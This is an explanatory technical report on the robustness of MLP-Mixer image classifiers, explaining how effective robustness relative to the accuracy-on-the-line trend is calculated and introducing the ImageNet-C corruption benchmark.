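# Effective robustness of MLP-Mixers under image corruptions and natural distribution shift

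## What an MLP-Mixer is and why its robustness is in question

An MLP-Mixer (or Mixer) is a neural network that classifies images. A team at Google Research published the design in 2021 as an alternative to the two that then dominated computer vision, the convolutional neural network (CNN) and the vision transformer (ViT). A CNN slides small filters across an image. A ViT cuts the image into patches and combines them by attention, which calculates for each new image how much each patch should draw on every other patch. A Mixer consists almost entirely of multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), without sliding filters or attention. An MLP is one of the simplest kinds of neural network, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and applies a nonlinear function to the result.

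Because of this plainness, a Mixer has few built-in assumptions about images. Researchers usually call such assumptions inductive bias, but this report uses the term architectural prior. A classifier's robustness is its ability to keep its accuracy when the test images differ systematically from the training images. It is an open question whether networks with a weak prior are more robust than others, less robust, or equally robust.

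### From image to label

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) describes models of several sizes. Mixer-B/16 is the "base" size with patches 16 pixels wide. It first cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into $S = 224^2/16^2 = 196$ square patches that do not overlap. The same matrix then turns each patch's pixel values into a vector of $C = 768$ features. The features are called channels, and each patch's vector is called a token. Together, the tokens form a table $\mathbf{X}$ with $S$ rows, one per patch, and $C$ columns, one per channel.

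Twelve layers of identical shape then rework this table, each in two steps. Token mixing works on the columns and so moves information between patches:

$$\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{W}_2\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_1\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i) + \mathbf{x}_i \qquad (1 \le i \le C)$$

Channel mixing works on the rows and combines the features of one patch at a time:

$$\mathbf{y}^{(j)} = \mathbf{W}_4\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_3\hat{\mathbf{u}}^{(j)}) + \mathbf{u}^{(j)} \qquad (1 \le j \le S)$$

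Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is column $i of the incoming table, and $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the same column after token mixing. $\mathbf{u}^{(j)}$ is row $j$ after token mixing, and $\mathbf{y}^{(j)}$ is the same row in the layer's output. A hat marks a column or row taken from the table after layer normalisation, which rescales each patch's features to a common mean and spread. The function $\sigma$ is the GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero. The four matrices $\mathbf{W}$ hold the learned weights. In Mixer-B/16, $\mathbf{W}_1$ expands a column from 196 numbers to 384 and $\mathbf{W}_2$ returns it to 196, while $\mathbf{W}_3$ expands a row from 768 numbers to 3,072 and $\mathbf{W}_4$ returns it to 768. The terms $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}^{(j)}$ at the end of the right-hand sides are residual connections, so each step adds a correction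 to its input instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the network averages the 196 rows into one vector, from which a linear classifier computes a score for each class.

The matrices $\mathbf{W}_1$ and $\mathbf{W}_2$ have no index $i$, so all 768 channels in a layer share one token-mixing network. $\mathbf{W}_3$ and $\mathbf{W}_4$ have no index $j$, so all 196 positions share one channel-mixing network. CNNs have long shared weights across positions, but sharing them across channels is much rarer, and even convolutions that treat each channel separately normally give each its own filter. Tolstikhin and colleagues tried giving every channel its own token-mixing network and saw no noticeable improvement. Token mixing uses only about 1.8 million of the model's 59 million parameters, or 3% (own arithmetic from the published layer sizes).

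### What the structure still assumes

Convolution has the strongest prior of the three operations. It assumes locality, which *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) defines as the notion that neighbouring pixels are more related than distant ones. It also assumes translation equivariance, which means that if an object moves within the picture, the features that respond to it move by the same amount but don't otherwise change. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), who introduced the ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, point out that a CNN has both properties in every layer.

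Attention builds in little of this structure. Any patch can use information from any other from the first layer, and the position embeddings initially contain no information about the two-dimensional grid, so a ViT has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Attention still uses the same rule at every position to compute, from the patches' contents, which patches should exchange information.

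Token mixing also spans the whole image from the first layer, but after training it applies the same weights to every image, with different weights for each position. A Mixer therefore needs no position markers, but it cannot learn a spatial pattern once and reuse it elsewhere. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives a small demonstration on synthetic sequences. A Mixer learned a linear map about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on cellular automata, where every position depends on the same small window of neighbours. According to the paper, this is probably because a Mixer must learn the window independently at each position. This limitation may also matter for photographs, because an edge detector is a local pattern that a network needs at every position.

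An MLP-Mixer has a weak prior. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpolated-MLPs*, count three sources of it: patch embedding, the shared weights in token mixing, and the shared weights in channel mixing. The residual connections add a mild preference for step-by-step refinement. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, regard the contribution of the residual connections as negligible but stress that patches and shared weights give a Mixer far more built-in structure than a plain MLP, which takes the whole image as one long list of numbers.

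In the Mixer paper, Tolstikhin and colleagues tested how much the model relies on the spatial layout of images. They trained a Mixer-B/16 and a ResNet-50, a standard CNN, on images whose pixels were scrambled in the same way every time. They then measured how well a linear classifier could label ImageNet images from the frozen features, given five labelled examples per class. When they shuffled the order of the patches, and the pixels within each patch by one common rule, the Mixer's accuracy curve exactly matched its curve on intact images, while the ResNet lost a good deal of accuracy. The Mixer's curves must match because reordering the weights of the patch embedding and of token mixing undoes the scrambling, so the two problems are the same for a network that starts from random weights. When they shuffled pixels across the entire image, the Mixer's accuracy fell by about 45% and the ResNet's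 by about 75%. A Mixer therefore has no built-in information about which patches are adjacent, but it does depend on nearby pixels being in the same patch.

The Mixer is a more useful test case here than a plain MLP because it uses neither convolution nor attention and still competes with models that do. A plain MLP would be a purer test, since it has no image-specific prior and is unaffected by any fixed reordering of the pixels, but it is much less accurate. With images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, Bachmann and colleagues reached 31.7% on ImageNet without extra training data, compared with 69.7% for a small ResNet at full resolution. Pretraining on a larger dataset and averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image raised the plain MLP's accuracy to 51.5%.

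### Training data and clean accuracy

How well an MLP-Mixer competes depends heavily on how many images it was trained on. Three datasets recur in this literature. ImageNet-1k, often just called "ImageNet", has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21k, which contains ImageNet-1k, has 14 million images in 21,000 classes. JFT-300M is a private Google collection of about 300 million images in 18,000 classes. Training from scratch on ImageNet-1k means starting from random weights and using only its training images. With pretraining, the network first learns to classify a larger dataset. Researchers then replace its final classifier with a new one for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and continue training on ImageNet-1k, a stage called fine-tuning.

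Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary ImageNet validation images that a model classifies correctly. The following figures are percentages for 224-pixel images and come from Tolstikhin and colleagues, who compared each Mixer with a ViT of similar size.

| Model | ImageNet-1k from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Pretrained on JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/16 | 76.44 | 80.64 | 80.00 |
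| ViT-B/16 | 79.67 | 84.59 | – |
| Mixer-L/16 | 71.76 | 82.89 | 84.82 |
| ViT-L/16 | 76.11 | 84.46 | 85.63 |
| Mixer-H/14 | – | – | 86.32 |
| ViT-H/14 | – | – | 86.65 |

The best Mixer result in the paper is 87.94%, from the largest model, Mixer-H/14, after pretraining on JFT-300M and fine-tuning on images of 448 pixels. Comparing that with the 76.44% of Mixer-B/16 trained from scratch overstates the effect of data alone, because model size, patch size and image resolution also differ. Mixer-L/16 allows a fairer comparison. Trained from scratch, it does worse than the smaller B/16, a sign of overfitting (fitting the training images without learning enough that carries over to new ones). Pretraining on JFT-300M improves its result by 13 points. As the pretraining set grows, its deficit against the ViT of the same size shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.6 and then to 0.8 (own subtraction from the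 table). For the base models, the deficit instead grows from 3.2 points to 4.0 between ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k.

Even these comparisons mix the effects of the training data and the training recipe. On the ImageNet datasets, Tolstikhin and colleagues trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with heavy augmentation (random alterations of the training images). On JFT-300M, they trained for 7 or 14 epochs with only cropping and flipping. These differences in recipe probably contributed to Mixer-B/16 scoring slightly lower with 300 million images than with 14 million. The recipe also includes the optimiser, and one optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), will matter later.

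In another experiment in the same paper, Tolstikhin and colleagues kept the recipe nearly constant while pretraining Mixers on random subsets with 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of JFT-300M. They adjusted the number of epochs so that every run had the same number of training steps. On the smallest subset, around nine million images, all the Mixers overfitted strongly. ResNets overfitted less, which the team tentatively attributed to the prior in convolution. As the subsets grew, the Mixers improved faster than the ResNets, and the large Mixer kept improving after the ResNet had levelled off. More data can therefore make up for a weak prior, at least for clean accuracy.

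### Two expectations about shifted images

A model's accuracy on clean images does not determine how it behaves on images with corruptions or natural distribution shifts. A corruption is a synthetic degradation, such as noise, blur or compression. A natural distribution shift comes from differences in how people took or collected real, unedited photographs.

An architecture's inductive bias might be expected to affect robustness to both corruptions and natural shift. Many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well but can give different predictions on other kinds of images. Convolution rules out many of these settings, such as those that use different features to recognise a dog on the left of the picture and a dog on the right. A Mixer allows them, so its training may end in a solution that fails on noisy images where a CNN does not, or the reverse. *On the Necessity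 of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes inductive bias as a constraint that guides a model toward a specific solution space, and names the Mixer as a design that keeps this constraint to a minimum in token mixing.

There is some weak evidence for this. Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, found ViTs more robust to corruptions than either Mixers or a ResNet-50 and attributed this to the architecture. But ViTs also beat Mixers on clean images in every matched pair in the table above, and a model that is better on clean images will usually be better on corrupted ones too. Wu and colleagues blended the weights of a plain MLP with those of a Mixer during training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. The unblended MLP reached 59% accuracy and the Mixer 63%, while a blend with 1% Mixer weights fell to 52%.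 They suggest that a similar drop with a CNN occurred because the two networks were heading for different minima of the training loss. That may be true, but two networks can have very different weights and still produce nearly the same outputs.

The rival expectation is that, with enough data, a network will learn much the same solution whatever its inductive bias. If the training images show dogs on both the left and the right, a network that treats the two sides differently will have a higher training loss, so a Mixer should learn roughly the rule that is built into a CNN. Dosovitskiy and colleagues summed up their ViT results as "large scale training trumps inductive bias", but they measured accuracy, not what kind of solution the networks had learned.

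Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how far the outputs of hundreds of trained CNNs, ViTs and Mixers depart from perfect equivariance when the image moves by a tiny amount. After training, ViTs and Mixers were often more translation equivariant than CNNs, and larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant whatever their architecture. Part of the explanation is that real CNNs are less equivariant than their design would suggest, because shrinking the feature maps and applying nonlinear functions to them both distort fine detail. This is the most informative of the early results here because translation equivariance is supposed to distinguish convolution, yet the architectural prior did not determine how equivariant the trained models were.

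A more recent comparison supports the same conclusion about architecture but is hard to reconcile with the claim about data. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the similarities that 162 vision models compute between object images into separate dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurs across models. Among 64 networks trained on ImageNet-1k classification, architecture had no statistically significant effect on this recurrence, but only six were Mixers, and the margin of error leaves room for a moderate effect. Swapping ImageNet-1k for ImageNet-21k also made no detectable difference, so the models may share much of what they learn for reasons other than the choice of dataset.

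The two expectations differ on effective robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy (the share of shifted test images it classifies correctly) minus the value predicted from its clean accuracy. The equivariance and similarity measurements above don't include shifted accuracy, and a low shifted accuracy alone wouldn't decide between the expectations, because under either one a Mixer that trails a ViT on clean images should also trail it on shifted ones. If the prior determines effective robustness, Mixers should be consistently above or consistently below the predicted value, even when compared with CNNs and ViTs that have the same training data and recipe. If the training data determine it, a Mixer pretrained on JFT-300M should behave more like a ViT pretrained on JFT-300M than like a Mixer trained from scratch.

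## How effective robustness is calculated

Effective robustness measures how far a model, such as a Mixer, is above or below its predicted accuracy on shifted images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and proposed the usual way of making the prediction. The paper explains the need for it with two imaginary classifiers. The first scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted images, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy but loses 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first. Effective robustness therefore compares each model with ordinary models of the same clean accuracy.

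### The calculation

1. Choose the baseline models. These are usually ordinary classifiers trained on the same dataset, without any technique meant to increase robustness.
2. Measure the clean accuracy and the shifted accuracy of every baseline model. If the shifted test set covers only some of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, measure clean accuracy on those classes alone.
3. Rescale both accuracies with the logit function, $\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1.
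4. Fit a straight line with slope $w$ and intercept $b$ through the rescaled points.
5. Insert the clean accuracy of the model under study into the line, and convert the result back into an accuracy with the inverse of the logit, $\operatorname{expit}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$.
6. Subtract this prediction from the model's measured shifted accuracy.

As a formula, the baseline prediction $\beta$ for a clean accuracy $x$ and the effective robustness $\rho$ of a model $f$ are

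$$\beta(x) = \operatorname{expit}\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

The logit is used because accuracy is limited to the range from 0% to 100% and a straight line is not, so two raw accuracies could have a linear relation only over a limited range. The logit is the logarithm of the odds that the model is right, and it maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, and a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the number of errors, adds 0.75. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the linear relation is much more precise on this scale than on the raw one. They mostly used the probit, a very similar function that inverts the cumulative normal distribution.

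As an invented example, suppose the line fitted to the baseline models has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.5, and a Mixer has 77% clean accuracy and 66% shifted accuracy. The logit of 0.77 is 1.208, and 0.9 × 1.208 − 0.5 = 0.587. Converted back from a logit, this is a predicted shifted accuracy of 64.3%, so the Mixer's effective robustness is 66 − 64.3 = +1.7 points. Its accuracy fell by 11 points under the shift, compared with the 12.7 points expected of a baseline model with the same clean accuracy.

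A model with positive effective robustness isn't necessarily useful, so Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when someone applies a technique to a given model. In their tests, the two measures gave opposite results for networks with adversarial training, which means training on images altered to fool the network. On a test that takes the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Among the ResNet-50 versions, however, adversarial training lowered shifted accuracy by an average of 8.5 points. The networks were above the line mainly because their clean accuracy had fallen so far. A weak Mixer could be above the line for the same reason, so its raw accuracies matter too.

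### How closely models follow the line

Taori and colleagues, whose study predates the MLP-Mixer, evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. They fitted the line only to the 78 standard models, with architectures ranging from AlexNet to EfficientNet, both CNNs. Another 86 models used some robustness technique, and 30 were trained on much more data than ImageNet-1k. These published counts total 194, which leaves ten models unaccounted for.

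The line fitted the standard models almost perfectly for ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line explains, was 1.00 after rounding. $R^2$ was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. It was 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames, with the lower value for the set whose categories match ImageNet's less closely. The models did not follow a single line on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

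Architecture made little difference to robustness once Taori and colleagues accounted for clean accuracy. Most robustness techniques also failed to move models off the line for natural shifts. The main exceptions among accurate models were trained on far more data. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, several networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5, and a large EfficientNet that used JFT-300M had 1.1. But a ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M had −0.23, so a big dataset doesn't guarantee a gain. In their narrower comparison of ResNet-50 variants, only models with more training data consistently improved both effective and relative robustness, but the effect was small and some of these models gained nothing.

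On image corruptions, by contrast, Taori and colleagues found several non-standard models far above the line fitted to standard models, using accuracy averaged over 38 corruption types. Yet effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A Mixer's result on noisy or blurred images is therefore a poor guide to its result on new photographs, and each test needs a separately fitted line.

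Miller and colleagues tested how broadly the linear relation holds, using more than 3,000 trained models on several classification tasks and an object pose estimation task. The table shows some of their fits. CIFAR-10 is the dataset of tiny images from the previous section, FMoW contains satellite images, and iWildCam contains camera-trap photographs of animals.

| Training task | Shifted test | $R^2$ | Models |
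|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected copy | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, changing model size, regularisation, optimiser settings or training time moved models along the line but not off it, as did training on random subsets with as little as 1% of the images. Non-neural classifiers followed the same line. Pretraining on other data had less predictable effects. After pretraining on ImageNet and fine-tuning, models stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW but formed a different one on iWildCam. The strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) during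 fine-tuning also affected that line.

Training a Mixer on more or less of the same data should therefore leave its effective robustness near zero, while pretraining it on a different dataset may or may not change it. In 2021, it was reasonable to guess, but not established, that an architecture as unusual as the Mixer would also stay on the line.

### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model in which the line follows from the geometry of high-dimensional data. The model has two equally common classes, labeled +1 and −1. The inputs of each class are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions around a mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ or $-\boldsymbol\mu$, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies the mean by $\alpha$, moves it a distance $\beta$ (a number unrelated to the baseline function) in a random direction $\boldsymbol\Delta$,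 and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$.

A linear classifier with weights $\boldsymbol\theta$ then has a clean accuracy of $\Phi\big(\boldsymbol\theta^\top\boldsymbol\mu / (\sigma\lVert\boldsymbol\theta\rVert)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Putting in the shifted mean and spread, and applying the probit $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides, gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\boldsymbol\theta^\top\boldsymbol\Delta}{\lVert\boldsymbol\theta\rVert}.$$

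The term with $\alpha/\gamma$ gives the same straight line for every classifier. The remaining term varies between classifiers, but it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. When $d$ is large, all the classifiers therefore lie close to the line.

How the weights were obtained doesn't matter, provided they contain no information about $\boldsymbol\Delta$. Pretraining can violate this condition because the extra images may contain information about the shift. So the theory gives a reason to expect extra data, more than architecture, to move models off the line. The proof covers only linear classifiers, so it doesn't cover Mixers, although some nonlinear classifiers followed the same trend in simulations.

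The theory also predicts that noise can break the linear trend. If the clean data vary more in some directions than in others, adding noise of equal strength in all directions changes the shape of the distribution, and the models no longer fall on a line. In that setting, a stronger penalty on large weights increases robustness, so a choice in the training recipe can move a model off the line. When Miller and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.44 for ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.93 for noise with the same covariance as the images. Corruptions followed a line more closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which supports measuring Mixers this way, but the fit still needs checking for each corruption.

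### How large a departure means something

Because test sets are finite, part of any departure from the line is due to chance. With 10,000 test images and 66% accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.34 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.5 points. If the clean accuracy in the invented example comes from the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it has its own error of 0.2 points, and the combined error is slightly over 0.5. The invented Mixer's +1.7 points is therefore about three standard errors from zero, but the −0.23 points of the ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M could easily be chance. These error estimates are probably a little too large, because the baseline models are tested on the same images. If those images happen to be hard, the baseline accuracies also fall, which lowers the line.

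Ordinary models also scatter around the line for reasons other than sampling. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much. It evaluated 36 models trained only on ImageNet, including some trained on small fractions of it. Their effective robustness had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on ImageNetV2, 1.3 on ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects), 1.9 on ImageNet-Sketch and 4.2 on ObjectNet. The baseline also included models trained on other data, which may have inflated the spread.

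On ImageNetV2, a departure from the line of less than about one point means very little for a single Mixer, and a two-point departure is as large as the best gains that Taori and colleagues reported for accurate models. On ObjectNet, a single model can be four points off the line without being unusual. Several separately trained Mixers departing in the same direction would be much better evidence than one large value.

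### Three sources of misleading values

Extrapolation is especially risky for Mixers because they are often less accurate than the models they are compared with. Suppose, in another invented example, that all the baseline models have between 70% and 85% clean accuracy. If two lines with slopes of 0.9 and 1.0 cross at 77%, they differ by at most about a point in this range, so the baseline data might not be enough to tell which is right. At 50% clean accuracy, the lines predict 37.8% and 35.0%. At 30%, roughly the accuracy of a plain MLP trained from scratch on ImageNet, they predict 22.1% and 18.7%. An error in the slope could therefore make a weak model seem to have more than three points of effective robustness.

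The relation between clean and shifted accuracy can also be nonlinear. On ImageNet-A, models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance, while above that level each additional point of clean accuracy brings at least eight points of shifted accuracy. This pattern results from how the test set was filtered, so Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines for models below and above the ResNet-50's accuracy. A line fitted only to strong models would give meaningless predictions for a weaker Mixer.

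A change in the baseline family can have just as large an effect. In the first invented example, raising the intercept from −0.5 to −0.42 raises the prediction from 64.3% to 66.1%, and the Mixer's gain of 1.7 points becomes a loss of 0.1. Shi and colleagues report a real case. When they fitted the baseline to models trained on ImageNet, on YFCC (a collection of captioned photographs), and on mixtures of the two, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of −2.8 points on ImageNet-R. When captioned web images from LAION replaced YFCC, almost the same group of ImageNet models averaged −9.5. Most of that change comes from the different baseline models. A statement that Mixers are "above the line" or "below the line" therefore means little without a list of the models used to fit the line.

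Training data causes the most serious problem, because clean accuracy is a fair measure of a model's general ability only if the clean test images resemble its training images. Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and it can classify an image by picking the class name that fits best. When the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models had higher ImageNetV2 accuracy than ImageNet models at the same level, except at very low accuracies. When it showed accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models mostly had the higher ImageNetV2 accuracy. Both plots used the same models and the same ImageNetV2 accuracies. Each group looked robust when the clean test set was unlike its training data, because that mismatch lowers clean accuracy and therefore the shifted accuracy predicted from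 it.

### Correcting for different training data

Shi and colleagues' solution is to use a clean test set for each training dataset. With accuracy $x$ on one and $y$ on the other, the prediction becomes

$$\beta(x,y) = \operatorname{expit}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y\operatorname{logit}(y) + b\big),$$

which is a plane instead of a line on the logit scale. To fit it, they trained models on different proportions of each dataset and on mixtures, so that the two clean accuracies did not simply rise together. YFCC and LAION have captions but no class labels, so they built test sets by matching captions to ImageNet class names.

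The plane fit much better than the line in some cases. In the comparison of ImageNet with LAION, $R^2$ on ImageNet-R rose from 0.216 with the line to 0.982 with the plane, and the mean absolute error fell from 9.2 to 1.3 points. Averaged over four shifted test sets, the effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 6.0 points to zero, and that of the YFCC models fell from 2.6 to 0.8.

Adding a predictor can never worsen a least-squares fit on the data used to fit it, so a better $R^2$ is not enough to justify the correction. Models left out of the fit provide a harder test. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, the correction reduced the average error from 22.6 points to 2.6, although 7.5 points of effective robustness remained on ImageNet-R. It helped much less for CLIP models with standard fine-tuning on ImageNet, where the average error fell from 2.4 to 2.2 points with YFCC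 pretraining and from 3.6 to 3.3 with LAION. These models are the closest match to a pretrained Mixer, which is also fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. A departure of two or three points after pretraining and fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret with either method.

The correction requires access to the training distribution. The most accurate Mixers were pre-trained on JFT-300M, which is private, so outside researchers can't build a matching test set for them.

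The choice between the single line and the plane also depends on the question being asked. Suppose pretraining on varied images makes a network better at both the pretraining images and shifted images. The single-line method counts the improvement on shifted images as effective robustness if ImageNet accuracy doesn't rise to match. The plane doesn't count it, because the second clean accuracy already predicts it. The single line therefore suits the question of whether a dataset helps on shifted images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts, while the plane is better for testing whether a model transfers unusually well given everything it has trained on. The simplest way to isolate the effect of the Mixer architecture is to compare models with identical training data, which avoids the problem.

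### When the linear relation fails

For some shifts, clean and shifted accuracy do not follow a line. Miller and colleagues' clearest example is Camelyon17, a set of breast tissue images in which the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% clean accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance for this two-class task) to 95% on the shifted images, and averaging over ten training runs per model did not remove the variation. Effective robustness can still be computed in such a case, but the result is mostly due to luck.

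Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an even sharper break on the same images. They took ten CNNs trained with different random seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten more seeds for one to ten epochs, producing 1,000 models. Among models built on the same frozen network, those with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The pattern was much clearer in another 24,000 models trained with a penalty that made the classifiers rely on different features. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

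Clean and shifted accuracy can be inversely related when a feature helps on the clean images and misleads on the shifted ones. If cows usually stand on grass in the training photographs and on sand in the shifted ones, a model that relies more on grass gains clean accuracy and loses shifted accuracy. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of the models they chose. When the group kept only the normally trained models with ten epochs of retraining and put all ten frozen networks in one plot, the inverse trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar clean accuracy and very different shifted accuracy.

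They also warn that testing many architectures does not guarantee finding different behaviour, since even CNNs and ViTs have similar failure modes. A good linear fit may therefore show that the tested models behave alike, but not that every model with the same clean accuracy would.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the positive relation between clean and shifted accuracy can reverse when the training set contains wrong labels, the network memorises them, and the data have many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the true class. They trained more than 400 models on a version of FMoW in which geographic region was misleadingly associated with the label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher clean accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The relation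 was positive without the label noise. It also stayed positive, though weaker, when early stopping, stronger regularisation or a narrower network prevented complete memorisation.

To memorise a wrong label, a network has to pick up on something peculiar to that image, and nuisance features supply it. This does little harm on clean test images, but a shift that changes many nuisance features at once can add up to a wrong answer. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier uses $k$ nuisance features with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and the shift pushes against those weights with an average strength $\gamma$ and random variation $\sigma$. If $C$ is the largest score that the classifier gives any clean input on the positive side, and $C \le \tau\gamma k$, then the shift flips a positive prediction with a probability of at least

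$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}.$$

With the other quantities fixed, this probability approaches 1 as $k$ grows. More training data may not help. In a linear simulation with noise on half the labels, larger training sets raised clean accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, because they also contained more wrong labels to memorise. That much noise is extreme, and the nearly perfect fit on ImageNetV2 suggests that no similar effect dominates there. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more data always improves robustness, especially for a network that overfits small datasets as readily as a Mixer does.

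In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) questioned what a good fit means. They derived conditions under which a shifted test set can reveal whether models depend on spurious correlations, which are associations, like the one between cows and grass, that hold in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Under these conditions, clean and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the leading benchmarks do have one, so by this argument they are poor tests of that dependence. If the argument is right, a Mixer exactly on the ImageNetV2 line could still rely on different spurious correlations from those a CNN uses.

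The line may also hide failures within a test set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a search method called OODSelect to look for groups of shifted images on which the usual relation between clean and shifted accuracy does not hold. In several widely used benchmarks, it found coherent groups where higher clean accuracy predicts lower shifted accuracy, and some of them made up more than half of the shifted test set. A search designed to find exceptions will find some, but groups of that size are hard to dismiss as minor. Two architectures with the same effective robustness on a whole test set could therefore differ considerably on parts of it.

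*Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, notes that shifts often change how common each class is and that accuracy may not be sensitive enough to register the effect. It therefore also compares models by macro F1, which gives every class equal weight. The problem is less of a concern for ImageNetV2, which has the same number of images in every class, than for test sets with classes of unequal size.

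## Mixers on corrupted images

Three studies from 2021 compared a Mixer with a ResNet-50 on corrupted images. The Mixer was clearly more robust in one, equally robust in another and slightly less robust in the third. The studies used the same benchmark but not the same error measure, and probably not the same Mixer weights or image preprocessing.

### ImageNet-C

The benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created by running the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through 15 kinds of synthetic corruption:

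- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches or shrinks small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 main corruptions has five severities, from barely visible to strong enough to make the image almost unrecognisable, so every image has 75 corrupted versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich also held out four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so researchers could tune their methods without using the main 15. They discourage training on any of the test corruptions but allow other distortions and ordinary augmentation.

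The usual summary of the results is the mean corruption error, or mCE. If $E_{s,c}$ is a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

Some corruptions are harder than others, and dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early CNN, puts them on a comparable scale. A mean corruption error (mCE) of 100% means that a model does as badly as AlexNet on average, and lower values are better. A corruption error of 92% on JPEG compression means that the model makes 92% as many mistakes as AlexNet on those images, not that it gets 92% of them wrong.

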